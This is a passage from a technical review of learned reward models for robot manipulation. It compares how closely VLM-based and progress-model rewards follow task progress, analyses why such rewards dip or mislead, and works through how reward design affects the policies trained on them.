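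The example trace has an $R^2$ of 0.78 against true progress. Lowering C's score to 0.36, as before, raises $R^2$ only to 0.81, because D's score is still 0.25 too low. So $R^2$ also changes little with the size of the fall. Detecting the fall would require reporting it directly, for example as the largest drop between successive states (0.20 and 0.01 for the two traces) or the share of steps on which the score goes down.

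A reward can have a negative $R^2$ even if it rises at every step. The scores 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 1 have a ρ of 1, but their $R^2$ against the drawer's steady progress is −0.55 because they stay far too low until the last state.

*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports $R^2$ between learned rewards and the benchmarks' ground-truth rewards. PRIMT trains its reward on preference labels that combine the judgments of a language model and a vision-language model. It also adds copies of preferred runs in which a language model has made one key moment worse. For comparison, the $R^2$ table includes a version of PRIMT without these edited runs and a version of RL-VLM-F.

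| Task | PRIMT | PRIMT without edited runs | RL-VLM-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg from the side | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Pick up an object | 0.84 | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| Stack a cube | 0.78 | −2.28 | −1.50 |
| Press a button | 0.87 | 0.53 | −0.61 |
| Open a door | 0.64 | 0.15 | −4.72 |

On four of these five tasks, the average of the true reward would have been a better guess than the output of RL-VLM-F. These errors are large, but their exact size is hard to interpret. If the true reward rises steadily from 0 to 1, a score that falls steadily from 1 to 0 has an $R^2$ of −3. A value as low as −4.72 can occur if the true reward hardly changes for most of the run, because the squared error is then divided by a small variance. The −4.72 for the door and the −1.50 for the cube therefore do not show that the door reward was three times as bad.

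The reference also differs from task progress, because a benchmark's reward can include extras such as the grasping bonus in the cube task. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also modified RL-VLM-F to make the comparison fair. They gave it their own prompt, used GPT-4o as its VLM, and had it compare sets of key frames from each run instead of single images, as in the original method.

### How closely current rewards follow progress

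Ni and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of learned rewards by progress rank correlation. They calculated ρ along expert trajectories on ten simulated tasks and averaged the results. Seven tasks come from Meta-World, and the other three involve folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water. The rewards were:

- PrefVLM, the method of Ghosh and colleagues, which starts from the similarity between video and text and asks people to correct doubtful labels, with a ρ of 0.09
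- RL-VLM-F, trained on a VLM's comparisons of single images, with 0.44
- ERL-VLM, trained on a VLM's ratings such as bad, average or good, with 0.48
- a reward trained on a VLM's comparisons of short videos, with 0.56
- the same reward with the VLM's estimates of how important each frame is, with 0.77
- CoRe, which adds a reward function written as code by a language model, with 0.88

The last three are Ni and colleagues' own method and reduced versions of it. They reimplemented PrefVLM because its code was not public, so its very low score may partly reflect the reimplementation, but the noisy door-opening curve from Ghosh and colleagues also suggests a low score.

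These results come from favourable conditions. Ni and colleagues made the robot arm invisible in the images, so it could not block the view, and moved the camera closer to the objects. An average over ten tasks can also hide a complete failure on one of them. Nine tasks at 0.98 and one at −0.02 average 0.88, the same as ten tasks at 0.88.

Ni and colleagues describe the reward with a ρ of 0.77 as nearly linear in progress. The curves might support this, but ρ cannot, since it would not change if the score rose very slowly and then jumped at the end. They also drew heat maps of the reward for different object positions, including ones off the expert's path, in two tasks, peg insertion and sweeping. PrefVLM, RL-VLM-F and ERL-VLM produced uneven maps, whereas CoRe's was the smoothest. Such maps are useful because a learning robot will put the object in places where an expert never would.

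The importance estimates alone have an average ρ of 0.48 with task progress, as high as the ERL-VLM reward. Even so, Ni and colleagues advise against using them directly as rewards because they are too noisy, and use them only to guide the training of the reward model.

### General-purpose progress models

The rewards above need training for each new task, but other models aim to score any task from a video and an instruction. *ROBOMETER* (2026), by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, describes one trained on over a million runs from 21 types of robot, including many failures. They tested it on videos from six unfamiliar scenes at three institutions and on outside benchmarks. Compared with the best earlier models, its rank correlation was 14% higher on average, and it was 32% better in relative terms at telling successful runs from poorer ones.

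Robometer trains on elapsed-time labels for expert videos. VOC also uses time order as its reference, so a high VOC on these videos shows only that the model learned its training target. For failed runs, which have no such labels, Robometer learns from comparisons between whole runs.

Ranking whole runs tests whether successful attempts score higher than failed ones, which ρ along a single run does not measure. Suppose a model's score climbs from 0 to 0.9 in a successful attempt and from 0 to 0.95 in an attempt that ends with the drawer jammed. The order within each run could be perfect, but training a policy on the score would favour jamming the drawer.

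Liang and colleagues also check whether a score depends on the instruction. They pair every video in a sample with every task description and measure how much of the total reward goes to the correct pairs. A score that rises for any smooth robot motion could do well on VOC, but it would give a video of a robot closing a drawer the same reward whether the instruction was to close the drawer or open it. Robometer gave a larger share of its reward to the correct pairs than the models they compared it with.

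RoboReward, one of the earlier models, grades progress from 1 to 5. As the five-stage example showed, a scale this coarse barely lowers rank correlation. Robometer divides progress into ten levels during training but outputs their average, weighted by predicted probability, so its score can change between any two frames. This distinction matters to users who plan to take differences between successive scores, even if the two models had the same VOC.

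### Does better agreement mean a better policy?

Ma and colleagues argue that VOC has "strong predictive power" for how well policies learn. Their evidence comes from seven tasks on a real two-armed robot. They trained one policy to imitate human demonstrations and another to imitate them with more weight on the steps where the VLM's score rose most. The table gives the number of successes in ten attempts, and some of these counts include partial credit.

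| Task | VOC | With weights | Without weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over a banana | 0.73 | 7 | 5 |
| Fold a dress | 0.66 | 7 | 7 |
| Close a laptop | 0.59 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Put a bowl in a rack | 0.57 | 7 | 6 |
| Hand over a pen | 0.43 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Remove gears | 0.19 | 4.67 | 7 |
| Open a drawer | 0.09 | 4 | 6 |

The rank correlation between VOC and the gain from weighting is 0.64, below the 0.786 needed for significance at the 5% level with seven tasks. Most of this correlation comes from the last two tasks, where the overhead camera did not show progress clearly enough. Among the other five, it is only 0.10. The experiment gives some reason to distrust a score with a VOC near zero, but it does not show that a VOC of 0.73 is better for training than one of 0.43. With ten attempts per policy, a difference of one or two successes could easily be chance.

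These policies imitated recorded actions, so their training could not lead them to behaviour that the score overrated. Ni and colleagues trained robots by trial and error, which is closer to the usual use of a learned reward. The table compares their average ρ with the average success rate on the seven Meta-World tasks, and lists two of those tasks separately.

| Reward | ρ, ten tasks | Success, seven tasks | Press a button | Hammer a nail |
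|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefVLM | 0.09 | 19% | 54% | 1% |
| RL-VLM-F | 0.44 | 57% | 0% | 73% |
| ERL-VLM | 0.48 | 37% | 33% | 9% |
| Video comparisons | 0.56 | 42% | 3% | 13% |
| Video comparisons with importance | 0.77 | 59% | 9% | 49% |
| CoRe | 0.88 | 99% | 100% | 98% |

The rank correlation between ρ and success rate is 0.83, but with only six methods this is not significant at the 5% level. The rewards with the lowest and highest ρ also have the lowest and highest success rates, and without these two the rank correlation drops to 0.4. Among the remaining four, rewards with a ρ of 0.44 and 0.77 led to almost the same success rate, 57% and 59%.

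The averages also cover different tasks. The ρ values include the three tasks with cloth, rope and water, for which Ni and colleagues report total reward instead of a success rate. On the rope task, PrefVLM came second with a total reward of 20.5 against CoRe's 20.6, despite its average ρ of 0.09. Testing whether ρ predicts success would require both numbers for each task.

CoRe's jump from 59% to 99% is hard to attribute to better agreement alone, because the full method also adds the reward written as code. That reward can use exact object positions, and it achieved a mean success rate of 83% by itself. It might help for reasons unrelated to the shape of the trace, such as giving sensible rewards in states that no expert visits.

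In the same experiments, the benchmark's sparse reward worked despite agreeing poorly with progress. It is given only when the task is complete, so it is flat for nearly all of an expert's run. If only the last of 30 frames counts as a success, its ρ with time is about 0.31. Robots trained on it succeeded 70% of the time on average, more often than with any learned reward in the table except CoRe. However, a robot has to succeed by chance before it can learn anything from this reward, and on peg insertion the success rate was zero. A flat reward that correctly identifies success can thus be more useful than one that rises over most of the run but is sometimes wrong.

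A third set of results shows no relation. In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured how well six ready-made rewards correlated with the ground-truth reward on five Meta-World tasks. They then trained policies on each reward using only a fixed set of recordings. Three of the rewards come from R3M, VIP and LIV, which are models trained on videos of people to produce useful image representations. The other three are based on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text. VLM-RM refines this measure by comparing the goal with a neutral description, and the number in brackets is the strength of that adjustment.

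| Reward | Correlation, average | Success, average | Correlation, closing a faucet | Success, closing a faucet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 0.41 | 39% | 0.68 | 26% |
| VIP | 0.39 | 59% | 0.85 | 41% |
| LIV | 0.07 | 48% | 0.56 | 42% |
| VLM-RM (0) | −0.005 | 52% | −0.29 | 60% |
| CLIP | −0.06 | 52% | −0.30 | 60% |
| VLM-RM (1) | −0.17 | 47% | 0.08 | 34% |

Across the six averages, the rank correlation between agreement and success is −0.03. It is −0.66 on the faucet task, where the two rewards that were negatively correlated with the true reward produced the best policies. It is 0.60 on the window-opening task and falls between these values on the other three. With only six rewards per task, any one of these figures could be due to chance, but together they do not support choosing a reward by its correlation with the true reward.

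The training method may explain part of this. A policy that learns from recordings stays close to the recorded actions, so it can succeed even with a poor reward if many of those actions are good. How a score is used in training also matters. When Liu, Bai and colleagues used the R3M scores only to decide which of two segments was better, and fitted a new reward to those labels, average success rose from 39% to 60%. For VIP, the same change lowered average success from 59% to 52%. A correlation calculated on the original scores would be the same before and after the change.

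VLP, the model the paper introduces, has a correlation of 0.72 in the same comparison. This figure describes VLP's preference labels, not a reward, so it does not belong in the table.

The ground-truth reward may also be a poor standard for comparison. Liu, Bai and colleagues trained policies on preference labels from VLP and, separately, on labels calculated from the benchmark's own reward. For pressing a button, the two sources agreed on 93% of the labels, but the policy trained on VLP's labels succeeded 90% of the time and the other 73%. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's reward does not accurately represent the goal of that task. If so, a learned reward could improve by disagreeing with it.

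## What in training and observation causes it?

A learned reward can fall while a task is being done correctly for several reasons. Some labels may be wrong, or training may credit the wrong frames for a correct label. The labels may also cover few states like the current one, or the image may not show how far the task has advanced. These problems often occur together, and the reward curve alone rarely shows which one caused the drop.

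### Wrong labels

Wang and colleagues compared their VLM's preference labels with labels calculated from each benchmark's own reward. They sorted the image pairs into ten groups by the difference in task progress between the two images. The VLM generally made more mistakes and more often gave no preference when the difference was small. The pattern was clearest for balancing a pole, opening a drawer and pushing a ball into a goal. On every task, correct labels outnumbered wrong ones.

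Errors like these would add small dips to a curve without changing its overall rise. A closed drawer is easy to tell from a fully open one, and such pairs determine the general direction of the score. The order of C and D in the example trace depends more on pairs of similar images. Suppose the VLM picks the right image in 60% of those pairs. If training includes only five of them, most of the labels will wrongly favour C about 32% of the time. With 101 pairs, that falls to about 2%. More labels would not help if the VLM was wrong about these images more than half the time, for example because a shadow made D look like a closed drawer.

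Ni and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to compare either single images or short videos. The table gives the averages over their ten tasks.

| Compared items | Correct | Wrong | No preference | Wrong, among pairs with a preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 41.6% | 15.6% | 42.8% | 27% |
| Videos | 51.5% | 15.0% | 33.5% | 23% |

Training leaves out pairs without a preference, so the last column gives the error rate among the labels a reward model would learn from. Videos lowered this error rate only slightly, and their main benefit was that the VLM gave a preference more often. The video prompt also includes pictures of the start and the goal, which may account for some of the improvement. Giving no preference is sometimes correct, since an untrained robot produces many pairs in which the object has not moved.

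A reward model trained on a VLM's direct image scores can instead learn a constant output, like the drawer reward that stayed at zero. Suppose the VLM gives 0 to 97 of 100 images and 0.5 to the other three. A model that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 0.0075, so learning to recognise the three exceptions improves the fit very little. Preference labels penalise a constant output more heavily. If every image has the same score, the Bradley–Terry formula gives each image in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69 for every labelled pair, however rare success is.

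It is less clear how much label errors contribute to the dips in rewards trained on preferences. Wang and colleagues also trained policies with labels from the benchmark's own reward, and the VLM's labels led to equal or better results on six of seven tasks. They plotted curves along expert runs only for rewards that came from VLMs or similarity scores, so it is unclear whether accurate labels would have removed the local minima.

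### Credit within a segment

A label that compares two segments of several frames constrains only their total scores. Suppose the preferred segment has three frames and the scores in the other segment add up to 1. The three frames could have scores of (1, 1, 1), which stay flat, (0, 0, 3), which jump at the end, or (3, 0, 0), which fall immediately after the first frame. Each sequence totals 3, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the preferred segment the same 88% chance of winning and the same loss in all three cases.

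Overlapping segments reduce the ambiguity but may not remove it. The table shows the drawer's true progress and an alternative score for the same six states.

| State | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True progress | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Alternative score | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

For any three successive states, the two rows give the same total: 0.6 for A to C, 1.2 for B to D, 1.8 for C to E and 2.4 for D to F. Comparing three-state segments from this run therefore cannot distinguish the two scores, even though the alternative score falls on four of the five steps.

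Other runs can distinguish these rewards, because the model has to give the same state the same score wherever it appears. If a robot pauses at A before moving on, the segment A, A, B totals 0.2 under true progress and 0.8 under the alternative. With enough varied segments, most such patterns would stop fitting the labels. Verma and Metcalf (2024) argue in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* that with too few, the choice between the rewards that fit becomes arbitrary, and a model can get the totals right while distributing them wrongly within each segment.

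This cause cannot explain the local minima that Wang and colleagues found, because each of their segments is a single image. It may matter more for methods with long segments. For example, *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses segments of 50 steps.

A partial remedy is to estimate how important each frame is and to encourage the model to distribute the total accordingly. Verma and Metcalf train a second model to predict what happens next from the preceding states and actions. Its attention weights, which indicate how strongly each earlier step influences the prediction, serve as importance weights $\alpha_t$. Each step in a segment then gets the target

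$$r^{\text{target}}_t = \alpha_t \sum_k r_\psi(s_k, a_k)$$

If the predicted total is 3 and the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the targets are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5. Training adds the squared difference between the predicted rewards and these targets to the usual preference loss. Ni and colleagues instead ask the VLM to rate each frame's importance while it compares the videos. They penalise the difference between these ratings and the distribution of predicted rewards over the segment.

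An important state can be a bad one. The moment when a robot drops a cup, for example, may be the most informative part of a video. In Verma and Metcalf's formula, the sign of the targets also depends on the total. With a total of −3, the same weights give targets of −0.6, −0.9 and −1.5, so the targets fall as importance rises.

In Verma and Metcalf's experiments, the weights raised the average normalised success rate on Meta-World from 0.56 to 0.66. Spreading the total equally over the steps did about as well as the original method, so distributing the total was not enough on its own to produce the gain. When they made the extra loss so large that the preference labels hardly counted, the robot learned nothing. On the window-opening task, the weighted method with 20% wrong labels outperformed the original method with perfect ones.

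These experiments measured policies, but Ni and colleagues also found that adding importance weights improved the trace, raising its rank correlation from 0.56 to 0.77. Success on peg insertion rose from zero to 36%. This is the closest test of whether poor credit assignment causes dips, but it does not isolate the cause, because the weights partly follow progress and so add information about the task as well as distributing the total. Verma and Metcalf's weights come from predicting the future rather than judging progress, so measuring their effect on a trace would be a cleaner test.

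### States that the labels rarely cover

Many methods take their training pairs from the robot's own attempts. At first the robot moves more or less at random, so most images show little progress. An expert trajectory therefore passes through states that are rare or absent in the reward model's training data.

Wang and colleagues draw pairs at random from all the images stored during training. For the drawer task, they request 40 labels every 4,000 steps, up to 20,000 labels. If 5% of the stored images showed the drawer more than half open, only about one random pair in 400 would compare two such images, or about 50 of the 20,000 labels. The model would get ample evidence that an open drawer is better than a closed one, but little about whether 90% open is better than 70%. The learned reward would probably rise early in an expert run and become flat or erratic towards the end.

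Ghosh and colleagues (2026) reported a related effect. They added small trainable layers to a frozen model that compares images with text, and trained these layers on preference labels and on predicting which action led from one image to the next. Without the action prediction, the robot's success rate rose at first but later declined. They attributed the decline to the preference labels coming from an earlier, weaker policy, so that the adapted model worked poorly on the states a better policy reached.

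This explanation is plausible, but the experiment removed the action-prediction objective without changing which states the labels covered, so the objective could have helped in other ways. A direct test would keep the number of labels fixed, take some of the pairs from expert runs, and compare the resulting curves.

Progress models trained only on successful demonstrations have the opposite imbalance, with many expert states and few failures in their training data. Poor coverage is therefore unlikely to explain a dip in reward during an ordinary execution of a familiar task, though it could explain one in an unfamiliar scene.

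### Features that merely accompany progress

A reward model can also rely on something that usually changes along with the reward but has no effect on it. Michaud and colleagues found that their model for Seaquest, an Atari game in which scoring a point earns a reward of 1, relied mainly on the score display. Removing the display made the model's output much noisier, although the game itself was the same. The same change did not affect a model for Breakout, where the displayed score changes one step after the reward and so is less useful for predicting it.

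Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in three simulated tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They generated runs by adding different amounts of random noise to an expert policy, and calculated 52,326 preferences from the true reward. They then trained one policy on a reward learned from these preferences and another on the true reward. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result for the policy trained on the learned reward first.

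| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Total learned reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 45.0 and 3.4 | 10% and 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 277 and 124 | 60% and 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 and 10.3 | 1% and 97% |

All three learned rewards predicted preferences accurately but gave the worse policy a higher total reward. The training algorithm had therefore maximised the reward it was given, so the error was in the reward.

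In the reaching task, the arm learned to fold up and spin. Fast joint movement correlated slightly with high reward in the training runs, and spinning produced far higher speeds than those runs contained. In the feeding task, nearly all the training runs approached the patient's mouth from the front. The learned reward increased as the signed distance between spoon and mouth decreased, and this distance keeps decreasing as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head.

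Tien and colleagues then removed inputs that play no part in the true reward. In the reaching task, removing joint angles and speeds improved the policy considerably, and performance worsened almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs left in. In the feeding task, removing irrelevant inputs did not help, because the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which is a necessary input.

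In their tests with imperfect labels, accuracy on new pairs similarly stayed high while policies became much worse. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from perfect labels on states from the training runs, but further from it on states that the new policies visited.

These experiments isolate a cause of bad policies, but Tien and colleagues did not measure dips along expert runs. Because their training data included expert behaviour, the learned rewards may look correct on expert runs and fail only on other behaviour. A misleading feature causes a dip during an expert run only when it stops tracking progress, as when someone hides the score display. A reward that rises smoothly during an expert run therefore does not rule out causal confusion, in which a model relies on a feature that only accompanies the one that matters.

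*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the same problem reward confusion and links it to agents that competently pursue the wrong goal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always on the right during training, and agents can learn to run to the right instead of learning to get the coin.

Progress models can likewise use elapsed time as a shortcut, especially if their labels come from it. A model that does this keeps raising its score even if the robot achieves nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that tests using only smooth, successful demonstrations cannot reveal this shortcut.

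### Hidden objects and camera position

A robot's arm often blocks the camera's view of the object it is moving. Even with a clear view, some changes are hard to see. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that moves straight along the camera's line of sight and so barely moves in the image. Likewise, a cube on top of another cube can look much like one behind it. A score based on such images may stay flat during real progress, and it may drop when the arm hides the object.

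Like Ni and colleagues, Wang and colleagues made the simulated arm transparent in the Meta-World tasks. Both teams did this for nearly all the image-based methods they compared, so their results do not show how much a visible arm would have mattered. With a transparent arm, the images do not change while the gripper approaches the handle, so a reward that scores single images has to stay flat.

Tu and colleagues tested the effect of the camera more directly. They fine-tuned Robometer, the general-purpose progress model, separately for four simulated tasks and evaluated it with 17 cameras. The table shows the average absolute error, on a scale from 0 to 1, relative to the true progress supplied by the simulator. Familiar directions are camera directions in the training data. The last column combines a camera in a distant direction with a second camera in a fixed position.

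| Task | One camera, familiar direction | One camera, distant direction | Two cameras together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 0.107 | 0.099 | 0.034 |
| Push a cube | 0.074 | 0.163 | 0.043 |
| Stack a cube | 0.140 | 0.135 | 0.045 |
| Insert a peg | 0.059 | 0.112 | 0.031 |

Changing the camera direction roughly doubled the error when pushing a cube or inserting a peg, but made little difference in the other two tasks. For pushing, it also lowered Kendall's τ, the share of frame pairs scored in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, from 0.82 to 0.71. The camera can therefore cause inconsistency by itself, but how much depends on the task.

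The large improvement with two cameras has more than one possible explanation, because the model in the last column also processes both images together and receives each camera's position and direction. Averaging separate predictions from the two cameras lowered the error for pushing and peg insertion, but not for picking up or stacking a cube. If the relevant part of the scene is hidden from one camera, the prediction from that camera is partly a guess, which still affects the average.

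*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) compared its own reward model, DiTaR, with earlier ones by measuring how much their rewards change when the camera view changes but the execution stays the same. In a Meta-World example, zooming the camera changed the average reward by 314% for VIPER, 42% for ReWiND, 34% for Diffusion Reward and 1.4% for DiTaR. In a broader test with a second camera on ManiSkill, another set of simulated tasks, the change was 18.5% for ReWiND and 3.2% for DiTaR.

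A change in camera view can shift the average reward without making the reward inconsistent. In the Meta-World example, zooming lowered VIPER's reward and raised Diffusion Reward's over much of the episode. If a fixed camera adds 0.2 to every score, the order of the states and the differences between their scores stay the same. The risk of inconsistency is greater with a camera on the robot's wrist, because its view changes throughout the run and a shift that depends on viewpoint can then appear as a rise or fall in reward from one step to the next.

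Lighting could have a similar effect, since a shadow or a change in brightness alters the image but not the task. A steady change might only shift the whole reward curve, while a shadow that moves with the arm could cause a dip. The camera tests do not show how large such effects are.

### Look-alike states and missing history

Even a perfect view may not show how much of a task is done. Suppose a robot opens a drawer, puts a cup inside and closes it again. If the cup is outside the picture at the start, the first and last images look identical. A model that scores single images has to give both the same score, and if it is trained to minimise squared error, its best prediction is the average of their target scores.

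| Moment | Closed, cup outside | Half open, empty | Fully open | Half open, cup inside | Closed, cup inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True progress | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Best single-image score | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The score falls on the first and last steps, although every step advances the task. Fixing this requires giving the model information about what happened earlier, which more demonstrations or a larger network would not provide.

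Learned rewards can also fall when a task repeats an action. Zhang and colleagues describe a robot that has to pick up and place several objects. The first and second pick can look almost the same, even though the robot has completed more of the task by the second. The reward may therefore rise during each repetition and fall at the start of the next. Giving the reward model a few recent frames helps only if they include an event that distinguishes the repetitions. Otherwise the model needs a record of which parts are complete.

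The reward model can also lack information about the current state. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model but left the spoon's position visible. The success rate of policies trained on the learned reward dropped from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy that could not observe the food succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so only the reward model needed this information.

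### Why similarity scores fluctuate

A similarity score depends on an image's embedding, which is the representation produced by a model such as CLIP. The embedding also reflects the background, the camera position and the robot's pose. Suppose opening a drawer fully adds 0.02 to the similarity over 50 frames, or 0.0004 per frame. If the arm's movement changes the similarity by up to 0.005 in either direction, the score can rise and fall many times while the drawer opens steadily.

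Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, plotted similarity-based rewards along an ideal run in which a robot pressed a button. The rewards fluctuated strongly and often fell even as the robot got close to the goal. They also mapped CLIP's embeddings of images from five tasks and three camera viewpoints in two dimensions, and the images grouped by viewpoint rather than by task. When they compared images from the five tasks with the five instructions, the correct pairs were only slightly more similar than the incorrect ones.

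These results are consistent with irrelevant parts of the image dominating the score. However, a two-dimensional map can distort distances, and the grouping by viewpoint does not by itself explain why the reward fluctuates in a run with a fixed camera. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the image model on 500 images from several viewpoints, after which the embeddings grouped by task. Their full method also changes how the reward uses these embeddings, so its better policies do not show how much viewpoint alone matters.

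In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh and colleagues attributed the noise to differences between the model's pretraining images and those from the robot's environment. Their 2026 paper provides some support. They compared scores along the same five expert runs in door-opening and drawer-closing tasks, before and after training small layers on top of the frozen model. After training, the scores followed progress more closely and no longer dropped abruptly.

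The added layers receive only the frozen model's image and text embeddings, so they cannot recover details missing from those embeddings. The original embeddings must therefore have contained useful information about progress that plain similarity did not capture. This makes a blocked view an unlikely explanation for the original drops in these two tasks. The result does not show whether the preference labels or the action-prediction objective caused the improvement.

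Even a perfect, noise-free measure of visual similarity will fall when a necessary step makes the scene look less like the goal image. In the cup example, the drawer is closed in both the initial image and the goal image, so opening it makes the images less similar, and closing it makes them more similar again. A text goal such as "the drawer is closed" has the same problem. Zhou and colleagues avoid some of these cases by splitting a task into stages, each with its own goal image.

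### Finding the cause of a particular dip

To identify a cause, researchers need to change one thing and keep the rest fixed. For each cause, the table lists such a test and shows how far existing experiments have isolated that cause's effect on a reward trace.

| Possible cause | Test | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Keep the pairs but calculate the labels from true progress | Measured error rates; effect on dips inferred |
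| Credit within segments | Check whether totals over training-length segments rise while single scores fluctuate | Partly isolated by adding importance weights |
| Poor coverage | Replace some training pairs with pairs from expert runs | Inferred |
| Misleading feature | Change or remove the feature but not the task | Isolated in Seaquest; otherwise mostly shown through policies |
| Blocked view or camera position | Score the same run from another camera | Camera effect isolated in simulation; effect of the arm alone inferred |
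| Look-alike states | Give the model the earlier frames | Follows from using single images; frequency unknown |
| Irrelevant content in similarity scores | Adapt the embeddings and score the same run again | Partly isolated in two tasks |
| Necessary detour | Compare each stage with its own goal | Follows from the definition of similarity |

Before running any of these tests, researchers can narrow the list of possible causes more simply by training several reward models on the same labels with different random seeds and plotting each model's curve separately. If the dip moves or disappears from one model to another, the labels probably do not determine the score well enough there, which suggests poor coverage or ambiguous credit. If every model has the dip in the same place, systematic label errors, a misleading feature or the image itself are more likely causes.

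## What happens to a policy trained on such a reward?

The same dip in the score can be harmless, slow training, or leave a robot stuck partway through the task. The outcome depends on how the training set-up turns the score into a reward and whether the episode (one attempt at the task) ends when the robot succeeds. The example trace is simple enough to work out each case.

### Crossing the dip

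Suppose every step pays the score of the state it leads to, and the robot keeps collecting 0.90 per step once the drawer is open. A robot that stays at C forever earns

$$0.55 + 0.55\gamma + 0.55\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{0.55}{1-\gamma}$$

A robot that carries on through D and E to F, and then stays there, earns

$$0.35 + 0.60\gamma + \frac{0.90\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}$$

Subtracting the first from the second and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ shows that carrying on is better when

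$$0.30\gamma^2 + 0.25\gamma - 0.20 > 0$$

The left side is zero at γ = 0.5 and grows with γ, so crossing the dip is better than staying for every discount factor above 0.5. Robot experiments usually use 0.9 or more. At γ = 0.9, crossing is worth 8.18 and staying is worth 5.5, and staying would become the better choice only if the score of D fell below −2.3.

The dip therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, but the robot still has to discover that policy. Suppose a half-trained robot that moves from C to D either pulls on to E and stays there, with probability $p$, or slips back to C and stays there. At γ = 0.9, leaving C is then worth

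$$0.35 + 0.9\,\big(6.0\,p + 5.5\,(1-p)\big) = 5.30 + 0.45\,p$$

This exceeds the 5.5 for staying only if $p$ is above 0.44. A clumsier robot learns to stay at C, which makes it even less likely to find out that F scores 0.90. If D scored 0.57 instead of 0.35, leaving C would be worth at least 5.52, so even the clumsiest robot would gain by continuing to try. In this set-up, the dip mainly harms exploration.

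### Hovering short of the goal

Many training set-ups end the episode as soon as the task is complete, so the robot receives the reward of 0.90 at F only once. At γ = 0.9, a robot that holds the drawer at E receives a total of 0.60/(1 − 0.9) = 6.0, while one that finishes receives 0.9. The best policy is now to keep the drawer 80% open and never finish.

Even if the score equalled true progress, staying at E would be worth 8.0 and finishing 1.0, so the dip does not cause this problem. The same fault appears in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, where an agent repeatedly collects a high value instead of moving on. A time limit does not fix it, since just two steps of hovering at E yield 1.14, more than finishing at once.

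An engineer could add a bonus for success, but it would have to exceed 5.1 at γ = 0.9 and 59.1 at γ = 0.99. Subtracting 1 from every score also works in this example, because each extra step then lowers the return. However, it rewards ending the episode by any means. From C, finishing would be worth −1.09, so a robot that could trigger an emergency stop without a penalty would get a higher return by stopping.

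### Paying for changes in the score

Potential-based shaping avoids the hovering problem. The robot gets a reward of 1 for success, plus the discounted change in score at every step, and the score of the final state counts as zero. With γ = 0.9, the three steps from C to the goal pay

- 0.9 × 0.35 − 0.55 = −0.235 from C to D
- 0.9 × 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.19 from D to E
- 1 + 0 − 0.60 = 0.40 from E to F

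Discounted to C, the rewards add up to −0.235 + 0.171 + 0.324 = 0.26. Staying at C gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.55 − 0.55 = −0.055 per step, for a discounted total of −0.55. The gap of 0.81 is exactly what the success reward alone would give, as the invariance proof requires. The table compares the set-ups at γ = 0.9.

| How the score becomes a reward | Stay at C | Finish from C | Stay at E | Finish from E |
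|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at every step, including after success | 5.5 | 8.18 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Score at every step, episode ends on success | 5.5 | 1.62 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| Score minus 1, episode ends on success | −4.5 | −1.09 | −4.0 | −0.1 |
| Shaping with a success reward of 1 | −0.55 | 0.26 | −0.60 | 0.40 |

Setting the final score to zero matters when an attempt can end in failure. Suppose the robot jams the drawer at E, which ends the attempt, and the last image scores 0.90. With a final score of zero, the reward for jamming the drawer is −0.60. If the programmer forgets this rule, the reward is 0.9 × 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.21, so the robot is rewarded for a failure that looks like success.

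Even with correct shaping, moving from C to D gives 0.18 less reward than staying at C for one step. A robot that has not yet learned what comes after D still has a reason to avoid it, so a poor score can slow learning.

*Event2Reward* provides evidence of this on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. It compared the success reward alone with shaping from three progress models, each with a final score of zero. Each method trained a small correction to the same frozen robot policy for the same number of steps. The table gives average success rates over five random seeds.

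| Source of the shaping term | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
| Robometer | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
| Event2Reward | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% |

Shaping with Robometer helped on two groups of tasks and hurt on the other two, most clearly on Goal, where success was ten points lower than with no shaping. This is consistent with the invariance proof, which concerns the best policy, not how quickly a robot finds it. With Event2Reward's own scores, shaping helped on all four groups.

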